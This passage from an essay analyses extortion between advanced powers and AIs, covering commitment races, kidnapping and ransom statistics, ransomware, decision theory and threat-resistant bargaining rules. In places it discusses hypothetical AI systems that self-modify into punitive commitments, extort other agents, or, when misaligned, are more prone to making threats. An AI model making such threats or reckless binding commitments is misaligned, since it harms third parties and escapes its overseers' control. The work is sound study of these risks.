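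The simplest way to resist such a threat is to have bounded utility. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility has no upper limit. If there were instead a largest possible loss $B$, a target that gave the threat a probability $p$ could refuse whenever $pB$ was smaller than the loss from complying, however much harm the mugger threatened. But once the harm was close to the limit, the target would hardly care whether a billion more people suffered. People who think that every additional victim matters as much as the last can't accept this, and they are the most exposed to such threats.

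The other main reply lets the target care without limit but makes it more skeptical as the claimed stakes rise. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, credits the idea to the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of $N$ others, so the prior probability of being in that position should be roughly proportional to $1/N$. Multiplying this probability by $N$ victims gives the same expected harm whatever $N$ is, so a mugger can't strengthen the threat by naming a larger number and has to provide better evidence.

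Yudkowsky illustrates a consequence of this penalty with a googolplex of lives, a number written as a one followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and displayed the machinery, the target would have to refuse to believe that so many lives depended on five dollars, because nobody could ever take in enough evidence to overcome the initial improbability. The penalty is manageable for smaller numbers. Yudkowsky estimates that humans should initially assign a probability of about $10^{-68}$ to being in a position to shape a future with $10^{80}$ centuries of life, but 226 bits of evidence would overcome this, and human eyes receive far more than that every second. He found the penalty unsatisfying but couldn't think of a better rule.

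He also complained that Bostrom's numbers were too small to cause the problem, because he would happily give the mugger's magic a probability below one in $10^{18}$. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later variation, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to plausible facts about how everyday actions might affect the long-term future instead of to magic.

A neighbor with a galaxy's worth of computers could also make a believable threat without magic. Its resources limit how many minds it could simulate, so a sufficiently improbable threat wouldn't justify complying. But if the harm would be 400 units and the demand is 10, as it was for the impartial power facing the richest threatener, a 2.5 percent chance that the threat is real is enough to make complying look worthwhile. This seems more worrying than the magical version, because a 2.5 percent chance is too large to dismiss.

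### Transparency and the race to commit

If powers could see inside one another, most bluffs would fail. Real threats would become easier to prove, but so would a target's determination to refuse. Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can read and perfectly simulate each other's source code. Both stable outcomes in Clifton's game, no threat and a threat the target gives in to, are still possible. Baumann finds no obvious reason to expect one rather than the other, and can't tell whether better prediction generally favors the threatener or the target.

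When only one side can read the other, the side being read may have an advantage. Baumann cites an argument that a transparent agent can make commitments that the better predictor will recognize, while the better predictor can't prove its own. So a target that is easy to read might do well to commit to refusing before the threatener commits. A threatener that is easy to read could use the same advantage against its target.

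In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that agents that care only about the consequences of their actions may commit to threats too early. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would damage their reputation too much. Whichever agent commits first can control what the other does. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully about what to commit to, even though they would all do better if everybody waited.

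In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give, and the other uses a different solution. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they are locked into war. Kokotajlo expects wiser agents to anticipate some of this but thinks the pressure to commit early could lead agents to act before they are wise enough. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

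The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which neither side needs to be confused about fairness. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, and both may lock in their demands before then. Making the commitments revocable might not help, because an AI known to back down when demands clash invites the other to demand more.

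Signals between galaxies take millions of years to arrive. Suppose the first power and its neighbor in Andromeda each commit at a random time during the same 10 million years. The chance is 44 percent that they commit less than 2.5 million years apart, so that neither could have known about the other's commitment when it made its own. For powers ten light years apart, the chance would be about one in 500,000. A race would make such blind commitments more likely, because both sides would try to commit near the start of the period.

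According to Clifton, transparency can both slow this race and intensify it. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device while there is still time to object. But in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other can see it happen. Clifton suggests committing to a threat only if the other side refuses a particular split of the prize, chosen so that both expect to do better than they would by racing. This works if both sides use the same rule for choosing the split. Kokotajlo's two AIs went wrong because they used different rules.

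A target might try to stay out of a commitment race by refusing to think about what other powers will do until it has made its own commitments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 online post about artificial superintelligence, originally relied on this idea. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal could still keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

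## What kidnapping abroad and data extortion show

A country with secure borders still has citizens abroad, where kidnappers can seize them. A company that can restore every file it loses may still suffer badly if somebody publishes those files. Kidnappers and extortionists have made such threats many times, so we have some evidence about how threateners and targets behave. We can use it to test parts of the mechanism, such as whether paying leads to more threats, but not to forecast conflict between advanced agents, which would differ from kidnappers and criminal gangs in important ways.

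### Why a family pays

A kidnapper who kills a hostage gets no ransom and risks a heavier sentence, so a family might reason that he won't do it. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) deals with this by assuming that kidnappers sometimes act irrationally. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends Selten's game.

The kidnapper takes a hostage and demands a ransom $D$. The family offers an amount $C$, which can be anything up to $D$. The kidnapper may then kill the hostage in anger, with probability

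$$\alpha = a\left(1 - \frac{C}{D}\right)$$

where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. A family that pays in full faces no risk of this, and one that offers nothing faces the whole risk $a$. If the kidnapper stays calm, he decides whether to release the hostage for $C$ or kill him anyway. Finally, the police catch the kidnapper with probability $q$, whatever he did. If they catch him after a release, he suffers a penalty $X$ and the family gets its money back. The hostage's death would be a loss of $W$ to the family.

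A calm kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing brings no money and a penalty at least as severe. The family therefore has only his anger to fear, and it pays in full as long as the demand is no higher than

$$D^* = \frac{a}{1+a}\cdot\frac{W}{1-q}$$

Above this level, the family offers less as the demand rises, and eventually offers nothing. The kidnapper does best by demanding exactly $D^*$, which the family pays, and the hostage comes home.

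Suppose $a$ is one half, $W$ is 90 and the police catch one kidnapper in four. The demand is then 40, and the kidnapper keeps it three times out of four, so he expects to collect 30. If the police start catching half of all kidnappers, the demand rises to 60, because the family has a better chance of getting its money back. The kidnapper still expects to collect 30, but his expected penalty doubles. Better policing therefore raises ransoms but makes kidnapping less attractive.

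If $a$ were zero, the family would pay nothing. The kidnapper's income depends entirely on the family's belief that he might act against his own interests, which gives him a reason to seem unstable.

Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage died. In their model, hunting killers harder does little to deter kidnappers, because the family pays, the hostage lives, and the kidnapper never faces the harsher pursuit. It affects him only if the family would find a death easier to bear with the killer in prison, and so would pay slightly less to prevent one. (Harsher pursuit might also make kidnappers control their tempers, but the model treats $a$ as fixed.) If the police were more likely to catch a kidnapper who released his hostage, perhaps by following the money, even a calm kidnapper might prefer to kill.

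### A government's promise not to pay

A government has to think about future kidnappings as well as the present one. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. As Sandler and Arce (2003) explain in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government in this model first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that terrorists will manage to seize anyone. The terrorists then decide whether to try.

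We can write their decision as a formula. Let $s$ be the chance that they seize a hostage and $p$ the chance that the government then gives in. A hostage is worth $m$ to them if it gives in and $n$ if it refuses, and a failed attempt is worth $l$. They try if

$$s\,[\,pm + (1-p)n\,] + (1-s)\,l > 0$$

If the terrorists fully believe a promise to refuse ransom, $p$ is zero. The promise then deters them if $n$ and $l$ are both negative, as when an unransomed hostage is only a burden to them and a failed attempt gets them arrested. But a group that wants publicity or martyrs may gain something even from a refusal or a failed attempt, and it will keep taking hostages.

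The government may also find its promise hard to keep. It doesn't know beforehand whom the terrorists will seize, and if the hostages matter enough, it may prefer to give in. Sandler and Arce point out that even Israel, which firmly supported refusing to give in, was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. They suggest that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment to stop itself from giving in. Lapan and Sandler also considered a version with several rounds, in which giving in once damages the government's reputation later.

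The U.S. no-concessions policy began as President Nixon's answer to a question at a press conference during a hostage crisis. Jenkins (2018), in the RAND review *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, describes how the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum in March 1973. Its demands included the release of the man who had assassinated Robert Kennedy. Nixon said that the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and killed the diplomats a few hours later, along with a Belgian official.

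His successors did not always follow it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping that Iran would use its influence to free Americans held in Lebanon. Some came home, but kidnappers seized others while the sales continued, so they still had hostages to trade.

### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

The best statistical evidence that they do comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). Its model treats the number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an average rate and estimates when that rate changed. The paper applies the model to three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten "Concessionaires" whose governments reportedly pay. The ten are Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

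Jenkins reports how often somebody made a concession for hostages from each group:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues found that terrorists' success in getting concessions encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more in 1978–2013. They concluded that the United States and Britain had avoided an 87 percent rise in 2001–2013 by refusing concessions. However, they did not claim that refusing would stop kidnappings, since terrorists also have grievances and want attention.

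Eight of the ten Concessionaires also belong to the European Union group, so similar results for the two groups aren't independent evidence. The table also shows that before 2001, kidnappers got concessions for American hostages more often than for hostages from the countries with a reputation for paying. Jenkins thinks this may reflect the secret deals over Lebanon and concessions by other governments.

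New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped. It attributes most kidnappings to general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The policy institute compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

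It did find a link between policy and what happened to the hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from the European Union, excluding Britain, but only 33 percent of the Britons and 25 percent of the Americans. Captors murdered 90 of the Westerners in the database, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. France tried to take a harder line from 2010, and 12 of the 16 deaths of French hostages happened after that, although some resulted from rescue attempts or reprisals for such attempts.

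Jenkins also reports a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, which found that jihadists executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western ones. He thinks US policy may be only part of the reason, since these groups hated the United States and were at war with it. Some may have taken Americans to kill them, in which case no ransom would have helped.

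Jenkins finds little evidence that the US policy deters kidnappers. The database he uses for his own count lists 356 kidnapped Americans from 1970 to 2016, about eight a year, and he warns that such small numbers make firm conclusions difficult. He finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them discourages it. In 1969, Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Guerrillas then kidnapped other diplomats, and by the end of 1970 Brazil had released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and agreed to free 70 for the Swiss one. But guerrillas in Uruguay kept kidnapping people even though the government refused to bargain, and in many cases they made no demands.

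### Why the studies disagree

The studies partly answer different questions. New America compares how many citizens of each country kidnappers took, while Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more people kidnappers would have taken if they had won more concessions. Americans could be kidnapped most often and still be safer than under a policy of paying.

The comparison between countries also depends on how many of their citizens kidnappers could reach. Relative to population at home, kidnappers took roughly three times as many Italians and French people as Americans, which seems to favor refusing to pay ransom. But they also took about three times as many Britons, whose government refuses too. A better comparison would use the number of each country's citizens where kidnappers operate, but nobody seems to have a good count. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda took many of its hostages in former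 French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. He also says that criminal gangs may seize anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists. If these gangs don't know their victims' nationality, they can't choose them by ransom policy.

This kind of selection could also make concessions look more harmful than they are. Suppose al-Qaeda expanded in North Africa for reasons unrelated to ransoms. A larger organization would take more Europeans and might be better at hiding and negotiating over them. Kidnappings and concessions would rise together even if neither caused the other. Loertscher and Milton thought the growth in jihadist kidnappings probably came from wider operations or more available victims, and they saw no discernible rise for France despite its reputation for paying.

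Secret ransom payments could hide an effect of paying on how many of a country's citizens are kidnapped. New America used public sources, which are more likely to miss a hostage who comes home quietly than one whose captors film his death. If kidnappers take 200 citizens of a country that pays and 100 from one that refuses, and half of the 200 come home before anyone reports them missing, the public record shows 100 from each. The unreported cases would all be releases, so the true difference in survival between the two countries' hostages would be larger than the published one.

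Kidnappers also care more about whether their demands are met than about who meets them. The US government has generally let families and companies pay ransoms abroad, and other governments have released prisoners to free Americans. A kidnapper who knows this may reasonably expect a ransom or a prisoner release in exchange for an American hostage. Kidnappings of Americans under this mixed policy are therefore weak evidence about a target whose refusal is final because nobody else will meet the demands.

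Concessions probably encourage some kidnappings, though the estimates of how many are fragile. The harm from refusing to pay is easier to see, though we can't tell exactly how many of the American and British hostages would have survived if their governments had paid.

### Threatening to publish

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal gang can sell the key. A company with good backups can restore the files itself, unless the intruders have reached the backups too. Late in 2019, a gang called Maze began copying victims' files before encrypting them, then threatening to publish the copies. Other gangs soon did the same, and the practice became known as *double extortion*. Backups don't prevent publication, because the gang has a copy of the files.

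It is tempting to conclude that better backups caused the change. Suppose that a company would lose 100 units if it lost its files and another 60 if the gang published them, and that restoring from backups would cost it 10. The most it would pay is then:

| | Gang only encrypts | Gang also threatens to publish |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | 100 | 160 |
| Good backups | 10 | 70 |

In this invented case, stealing the files adds 60 to what a gang can get whether or not the company has backups, so gangs would have had a reason to steal them even if companies had no backups. But if a company can't afford to pay more than 100, the theft adds 60 if it has backups and nothing if it doesn't. Backups also make encryption much less profitable, which could lead some gangs to skip it and only steal files.

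Better backups probably contributed to the shift, but the timing can't show how much, because other things were changing at about the same time. Many gangs had moved from infecting single computers to breaking into whole company networks, where they had time to find and copy valuable files. In 2018, the European Union had also introduced large fines for failing to protect personal data, which gave companies more to fear from a leak. Payment rates wouldn't settle the question either, since victims may refuse to pay because they have backups or because they doubt that a gang will delete what it stole. Many of the published rates also come from firms that negotiate for victims or sell them security, and those firms' clients may not be typical.

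The doubts about deletion are justified. When Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized the systems of the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid.

The extortion of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy centers, reached people who had never controlled the stolen data. An intruder had copied the records of roughly 33,000 patients from a badly protected database. In 2020, an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth about 450,000 euros, from the company and began publishing records when it didn't pay. He then emailed patients and demanded 200 euros in bitcoin from each to keep their records private. A Finnish district court convicted a man of the crimes in 2024.

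The patients could do nothing to protect what they had told their therapists, because it was in the company's database. When the company's defenses failed, the extortionist could threaten the patients without breaking into their homes or computers. If all 33,000 had paid, he would have collected 6.6 million euros, almost 15 times what he had demanded from the company.

### From kidnappers to defended powers

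Protecting one target often leads threateners to choose another. Sandler and Arce report that after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately turned from hijacking planes to kidnapping people. When one embassy adds guards and walls, terrorists can choose a less protected one. Argentina's government refused to bargain, so guerrillas began kidnapping corporate executives. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, the kidnappers took local employees instead.

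If a power makes its own territory safe, its neighbors might similarly start threatening animals elsewhere. But they may instead give up. Sandler and Arce note that if enough countries protect themselves, terrorists may expect to gain so little from any attack that they make none. Giving up is less likely when the threatener can do the harm on its own land.

A reputation for refusing to pay should matter between defended powers too, but third parties could undermine it, as they do in kidnapping. If the first power refuses the neighbor's demand over the farms and an ally that also cares about animals pays instead, the neighbor still learns that threatening animals is profitable. LockBit's victims had the opposite problem, because they couldn't see what was on the gang's servers and had to rely on its reputation for keeping its word.

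The police are the largest difference. Jenkins concludes that the most important influence on kidnapping is what happens to the kidnappers. American families routinely pay ransoms for relatives kidnapped at home, often with help from the FBI, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the kidnappers expect arrest and severe punishment. In Selten's game, kidnapping is profitable if

$$\frac{a}{1+a}\,W > qX$$

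A threatener behind strong defenses has nothing to fear from police, so $q$ is zero, and any chance that they will kill in anger makes the threat worthwhile.

Kidnapping groups also had many chances to learn who pays, since New America's 1,185 cases happened within 16 years. Powers in different galaxies would have far fewer such chances, because their messages take so long to arrive.

Human psychology affects both sides of a kidnapping. In Selten's model, the family pays because it fears the kidnapper's anger, and some terrorists want publicity or revenge more than money. An advanced agent might feel no anger, though it could make its threat just as believable by committing to carry it out. If it wanted only resources, it would gain nothing from publicity. If it also believed a promise to refuse its demands, that promise might deter it more reliably than similar promises have deterred terrorists.

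## Refusing to pay and agreeing not to threaten

If a power always refuses to pay and its neighbors know this, it should never receive a demand, because they would gain nothing by making one. But if somebody threatens it anyway, it has to accept a loss of 10 in Clifton's threat game, when paying would have limited the loss to 5. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would still refuse at that point.

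### Judging the act or the policy

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act only by what it will cause. When a neighbor that has bound itself to build the farms makes a demand, refusing can't undo the demand and leads to a worse outcome than paying, so the agent pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that such an agent may also be a poor extortionist, because it has no reason to carry out its own threats after a refusal. Baumann compares the agent to the hitchhiker in a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man dying in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift to town, but the driver can tell that he would have no reason to pay once he got there, and leaves him behind.

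A causal decision theorist can protect itself if it acts before the demand arrives. For example, it could announce publicly that it will never pay, so that paying would damage its credibility. If that damage amounted to 6 units in Clifton's game, the agent would lose 11 units by paying and 10 by refusing, so it would refuse.

Other decision theories may let an agent refuse without this preparation. An *evidential* decision theorist judges an act by what it would be evidence for. A *timeless* decision theorist reasons as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure appears, including in a threatener's model. Both take into account the link between how a target would respond to a threat and whether anyone makes one. Baumann argues that if refusing makes threats sufficiently less likely, such agents should refuse even though the ordinary calculation favors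 paying.

However, if a target that has read the demand takes it as given that the neighbor made it, refusing can only make later threats less likely. An *updateless* decision theorist avoids this problem by asking which policy would have looked best before it learned anything, then following that policy whatever it learns. It can refuse even after reading the demand, and Baumann suggests that it might ignore any evidence that the threat is credible.

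The same reasoning could discourage agents from making threats. Before an updateless agent knows its position, it might consider itself equally likely to threaten or be threatened. Baumann thinks such an agent might never use extortion, even when it would profit, if its decisions are closely enough linked to those of other agents. But a neighbor that cares about nothing beyond its border may see little connection between its decisions and those of the agents it threatens.

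### When refusal goes wrong

It is tempting to conclude that ideal agents never pay and therefore never face threats. This would follow if every threatener could predict its target perfectly, had not yet committed itself, and wanted only resources. Outside those conditions, a refusing target will sometimes suffer the harm. Let $n_P$ be the number of demands that a target can expect if it always pays, and $n_R$ the number of executed threats it can expect if it always refuses. If each demand is for $D$ and each executed threat does harm $H$, refusing is better when

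$$\frac{n_P}{n_R} > \frac{H}{D}$$

In Clifton's game, refusing is therefore better than paying only if paying brings more than two demands for every threat that would be carried out under refusal. For the impartial power that faced 400 units of harm and a demand for 10, paying must bring more than 40 demands for each such threat. The hostage studies found that concessions increased kidnappings by at most 87 percent, a factor of less than two, though kidnappers are probably much worse than an advanced agent would be at predicting how their targets will respond.

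A threatener may misjudge the target, or commit itself before it can learn the target's policy. The target can reduce these risks by making its policy easy to see, but distant neighbors will still rely on old information. The prospect of refusal doesn't deter a neighbor that enjoys the harm. Its offer to stop is closer to trade, so a rule against giving in to extortion may not apply, but the target first has to tell such a neighbor from an extortionist.

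If the target makes an exception for a threatener that can no longer back down, other neighbors have a reason to lock themselves in. Diffractor (2022) argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that someone might reasonably give in to an opponent locked into doing harm by pure accident, and still refuse to give in to one that had any other choice. The distinction makes sense, but it gives threateners a reason to make their commitments look like accidents.

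A policy of never giving in to threats also requires agreement about what a threat is. In the game of Chicken, each driver can decide to go straight and claim that the other, by refusing to swerve, is threatening to crash. If both have promised never to give in to threats, they collide.

Each of these mistakes is worse when the harm is mass suffering. A rich threatener can keep adding farms, so $H$ may be very large compared with anything the target could hand over. If a power that refuses faces a 1 percent chance that the threat is carried out, its expected loss is 0.1 units when the harm is 10 units and 100 units when the harm is 10,000. The animals also suffer most of the consequences, though they had no part in choosing the policy.

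### Paying some of the time

A target can adopt a policy between always paying and never paying. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting less than a fair share only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair deal.

In his example, two players would each get 12 from a fair deal and 8 if they failed to agree. The first player proposes to take 14 and give the second 9. The second player should refuse, although 9 is better than 8, because otherwise anyone who could predict its response would make the same offer. But suppose the first player honestly believes that a fair split would be 13 for itself and 11 for the second player. They could settle on 11 for the first player and 10 for the second. Each would then get less than by accepting the other's idea of fairness, so neither would gain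 from having a biased one.

Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail, since a successful blackmailer ends up better off than under the fair outcome. The rule assumes each player already has some way of deciding what is fair, which he calls "magical". *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) states the rule formally by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

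Some readers of Yudkowsky's post thought the players could waste less by giving each side exactly what the other considered fair. Another reader defended keeping at least a small penalty for unfair demands, because a player that lost nothing by making one might do so out of spite.

Yudkowsky later described a version that uses chance. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 12 units, and the other can accept or reject the proposal, with rejection leaving both with nothing. If the proposer offers 5 and keeps 7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the proposer expects slightly less than the 6 units it would have received from an even split. The responder still gets 5 units most of the time, which is better than rejecting every unfair offer.

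We can apply this to extortion by treating the absence of a threat as the fair outcome. The threatener gains $D$ if the target pays and loses $c$ if it has to carry out the threat, so the target should pay with a probability just below

$$\frac{c}{c+D}$$

With Clifton's payoffs this is 2/7, the same probability that made threats profitable. If the farms take 10 units of the neighbor's resources and it demands 45, the first power can safely give in about 18 percent of the time. If the farms take 1 unit, it can safely give in only about 2 percent of the time. The rule therefore allows giving in least often when the threatener can do harm with few resources, which is the main danger with outside values.

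For farms that cost 10 units and do 100 units of harm, the rule reduces the first power's average loss after a threat from 100 to about 90. It also guarantees that a correctly informed threatener expects to lose slightly by making the threat. But the neighbor may be misinformed, and if the first power isn't sure what the farms would cost, it has to use a low estimate.

### A fair share that doesn't depend on threats

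Yudkowsky's rule needs a definition of fairness that a threatener can't manipulate, and standard bargaining theory doesn't supply one. As Esteban and Sakovics explain, the theory begins by reducing a dispute to the set of possible agreements and a *threat point*, the outcome if the parties disagree. Under Nash's solution, the neighbor is therefore rewarded for not building farms it never wanted.

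Diffractor criticizes the *CoCo value*, a way of dividing gains between players who can pay each other, because it gives everyone a reason to develop nastier threats, even though nobody carries them out. As in Nash's theory, each side picks a threat as its fallback, and they split the gain from agreement equally. Somebody who invents a costless way to do $1,000 of harm can therefore expect a payment of $500 for not using it.

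The CoCo value follows from a list of conditions that each look reasonable, so avoiding this result means dropping one of them. Diffractor drops the condition that having more options never makes a player worse off. This condition can fail in the game of Chicken, where a sensible opponent will swerve to avoid a driver whose car never had a steering wheel, but if the car gets one, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve sometimes.

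Diffractor's first alternative is to use only fallbacks that each side would choose for its own sake if talks broke down. A neighbor that dislikes farming wouldn't build the farms in that situation, so the fallback is empty land and the payment is zero. But many games have several such fallbacks, and Diffractor has no satisfactory way of choosing among them.

Diffractor then proposed the *ROSE value*, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. In the simplest case, one player can only make payments and the other chooses an action. The payer pays the other just enough to choose the action with the highest total payoff for the two of them, which leaves the other barely better off than if it had chosen its own favorite action without payment. When both can act, the calculation averages over who moves first. The first mover assumes that the other will respond in its own interest and offers the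 smallest payment that would change that response.

For farms that do 100 units of harm to the first power, the two methods give these payments:

| The neighbor's own interest in the farms | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| They would cost it 10 | 45 | 0 |
| They would benefit it by 10 | 55 | 10 |

The ROSE value gives the extortionist nothing and compensates the honest farmer for what the farmer gives up. More generally, Diffractor proves that everyone's ROSE value stays the same if every player is given buttons that destroy the others' payoffs, where pressing them loses the presser nothing. Each player also gets at least what it could guarantee itself however the others behaved.

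However, this protection only covers harm that hurts the target equally whatever it does. A threatener can instead make the harm depend on the target's behavior. Suppose the neighbor can build a machine that will fill its land with farms unless the first power gives up 40 units of territory. If this machine is one of the moves in the game, the neighbor's ROSE value is 20. Diffractor acknowledges that threateners still gain from such conditional threats, but the gain depends on what the threatener could obtain, not on how bad the harm would be. If the farms would do 1,000 units of harm and the first power had only 100 units of territory to give, the neighbor's ROSE value could be at most 50, while its CoCo value would be 495.

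Neither rule forces a threatener to accept it. A neighbor that prefers Nash's solution can still demand 45. The target could combine the two rules by using the ROSE value to decide what is fair and Yudkowsky's rule to respond to anyone who demands more.

### Who would have built the farms anyway?

Either proposal requires the target to know what its neighbor would have done without hope of payment. Baumann suggests defining this default as what an agent would do if it only maximized its own utility, but he doesn't think the definition always works. For example, an egoist would by default leave a stranger to drown, so a law that punishes him for this technically extorts his help, even though most people benefit from the law and consider it legitimate. Baumann suspects the deciding factor may be whether a practice leaves the average agent better or worse off than if nobody used it.

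Refusing on principle to pay a neighbor that really wants meat would condemn the animals for no reason. But if the first power pays only honest farmers, extortionists have a reason to pose as them. Suppose that running a small farm loses 1 unit a year, and that ten years of farming would convince the first power to pay 20 units for its closure. The neighbor makes a profit of 10 by farming at a loss. (The target has the opposite temptation, since it can save money by accusing an honest farmer of extortion.)

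A more advanced neighbor might not need to pretend. It could modify itself to enjoy farming and then truthfully say that it would build the farms whatever the first power did. A reader of Diffractor's post objected more generally that if fallbacks depend on what the players want, the players have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. The target would have to work out whether the neighbor would have changed its preferences without the prospect of a payment, which means investigating the neighbor's history as well as its current preferences.

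One precaution is to pay only for farms that the neighbor started before it could have known that anyone would pay. The speed of light makes this easier to check between distant powers. Farms that the first power sees in Andromeda today existed 2.5 million years ago, when their owners saw the first power as it was 5 million years ago. If the first power began showing its concern for animals less than 5 million years ago, those farms weren't a response to that concern. But their owners may have guessed that somebody would eventually care. The precaution also treats any neighbor that takes up farming later as an extortionist, even if it does so honestly.

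In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) considers the boundaries of living systems a missing concept in the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory, and thinks that adding them might help explain how rational agents should deal with one another. A natural way to apply this is to use a different baseline, a world in which every agent stays within its own boundaries. A robber who demands money in return for not shooting is then an extortionist because shooting would violate the victim's boundary, and the victim can tell this without knowing whether the robber enjoys shooting people.

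This test works well for invasion and theft, but it gives the wrong answer about the farms. The neighbor builds them on its own land with its own resources and never crosses the first power's border. If only the two powers' boundaries count, the neighbor is free to build as many farms as it likes, and a payment to stop it looks like an ordinary trade. The test would classify the farms as a violation only if it also protected the animals' boundaries, which the neighbor would probably reject. Even then, it isn't clear how to treat a threat to create beings that don't yet exist.

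### Punishing extortion together

Most of these remedies change how the target behaves. In *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures*, Baumann argues that changing how threateners behave is equally important, at least as a starting assumption. He compares this to saving lives in a war. Averaged over all soldiers, the expected number of kills equals the expected number of deaths, so making a randomly chosen soldier less likely to kill is worth as much as making him less likely to die. Similarly, every executed threat has a threatener and a target.

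The comparison assumes that we can influence both sides equally. If a few bad actors make most of the threats and nobody can influence them, it is better to work on the targets. Baumann gives the example of AI systems that don't share their makers' goals, which may be more likely to extort others and harder to influence. But if advanced AI could work out by itself how to respond to threats, it would matter most that powerful future agents are reluctant to make threats and willing to cooperate against extortion.

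Potential targets could promise to support each other if anyone threatens one of them. The threatener's defenses may be too strong for them to retaliate by force, but they could refuse to trade with it. Suppose the neighbor demands 20 units. If it carried out its threat, it would lose 10 units on the farms and 3 more for each coalition member that stopped trading with it. With four members, it would lose 22 units, more than the 20 it could gain from the threat. This works only if the members keep their promises and the neighbor needs their trade.

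Baumann distinguishes disapproval of extortion itself from disapproval of the harm a particular threat would cause. If the first power is the only one that cares about animals, it needs allies who disapprove of extortion itself and would punish it even if they didn't mind the farms. These allies might still tolerate a threat made in retaliation for an earlier offense, whereas allies who hated the farms would object to them whatever the neighbor's reason for building them.

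The first power could therefore try to persuade other powerful agents to care about animals. If it succeeded, threateners would face more opponents and might themselves come to dislike the farms. But animals would also become a more attractive target for extortion, because more powers would be willing to pay for their safety. Baumann considers the benefits only a weak argument for spreading one's values and isn't sure they outweigh this risk.

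### Laws, treaties and the people who wouldn't sign

Most agents have some reason to support measures against extortion, because targets lose more than threateners gain. Suppose everyone plays Clifton's game repeatedly, sometimes as threatener and sometimes as target, and targets refuse a fifth of all demands. On average, a threatener gains 3.6 units from each threat and its target loses 6. An agent equally likely to be on either side therefore loses an average of 1.2 units per threat. An agent benefits from extortion only if it expects to be the threatener more than 62.5 percent of the time.

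Baumann argues on this basis that agents who don't know whether they will make threats or face them should favor general measures against threats. The argument is weaker for threats against outside values. A power that cares about nothing beyond its border knows that nobody can threaten it in this way, so it may expect always to be the threatener.

Even powers that would benefit from measures against extortion may not contribute to them. Suppose that a system for detecting and punishing extortion takes 10 units of resources to build and is worth 3 units to each of ten powers. Together they would gain 30 units, but none would build it alone, and each would prefer that the others build it. Baumann compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, in which those most exposed to extortion have the most reason to contribute. He is also unsure whether such measures are worth what the average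 agent would have to give up for them.

A treaty between powers that nobody can invade would have no police to enforce it. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI might make contracts impossible to break, which could replace some of the missing enforcement. But a threatener could use the same kind of contract to commit itself to carrying out its threats, unless the treaty came first.

Forethought also doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable". It doesn't explain the doubt at length, but we can see some obstacles. A power that expects to profit from extortion has no reason to sign unless the others compensate it, and compensating it would reward its ability to make threats. The negotiations might also take place under threat, since the result of any bargain depends, as Forethought notes, on who has power and what would happen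 without an agreement. A signatory that later became strong enough to profit from extortion would have a reason to leave. The powers might therefore do best to sign an unbreakable treaty early, before they know who will be able to threaten whom.

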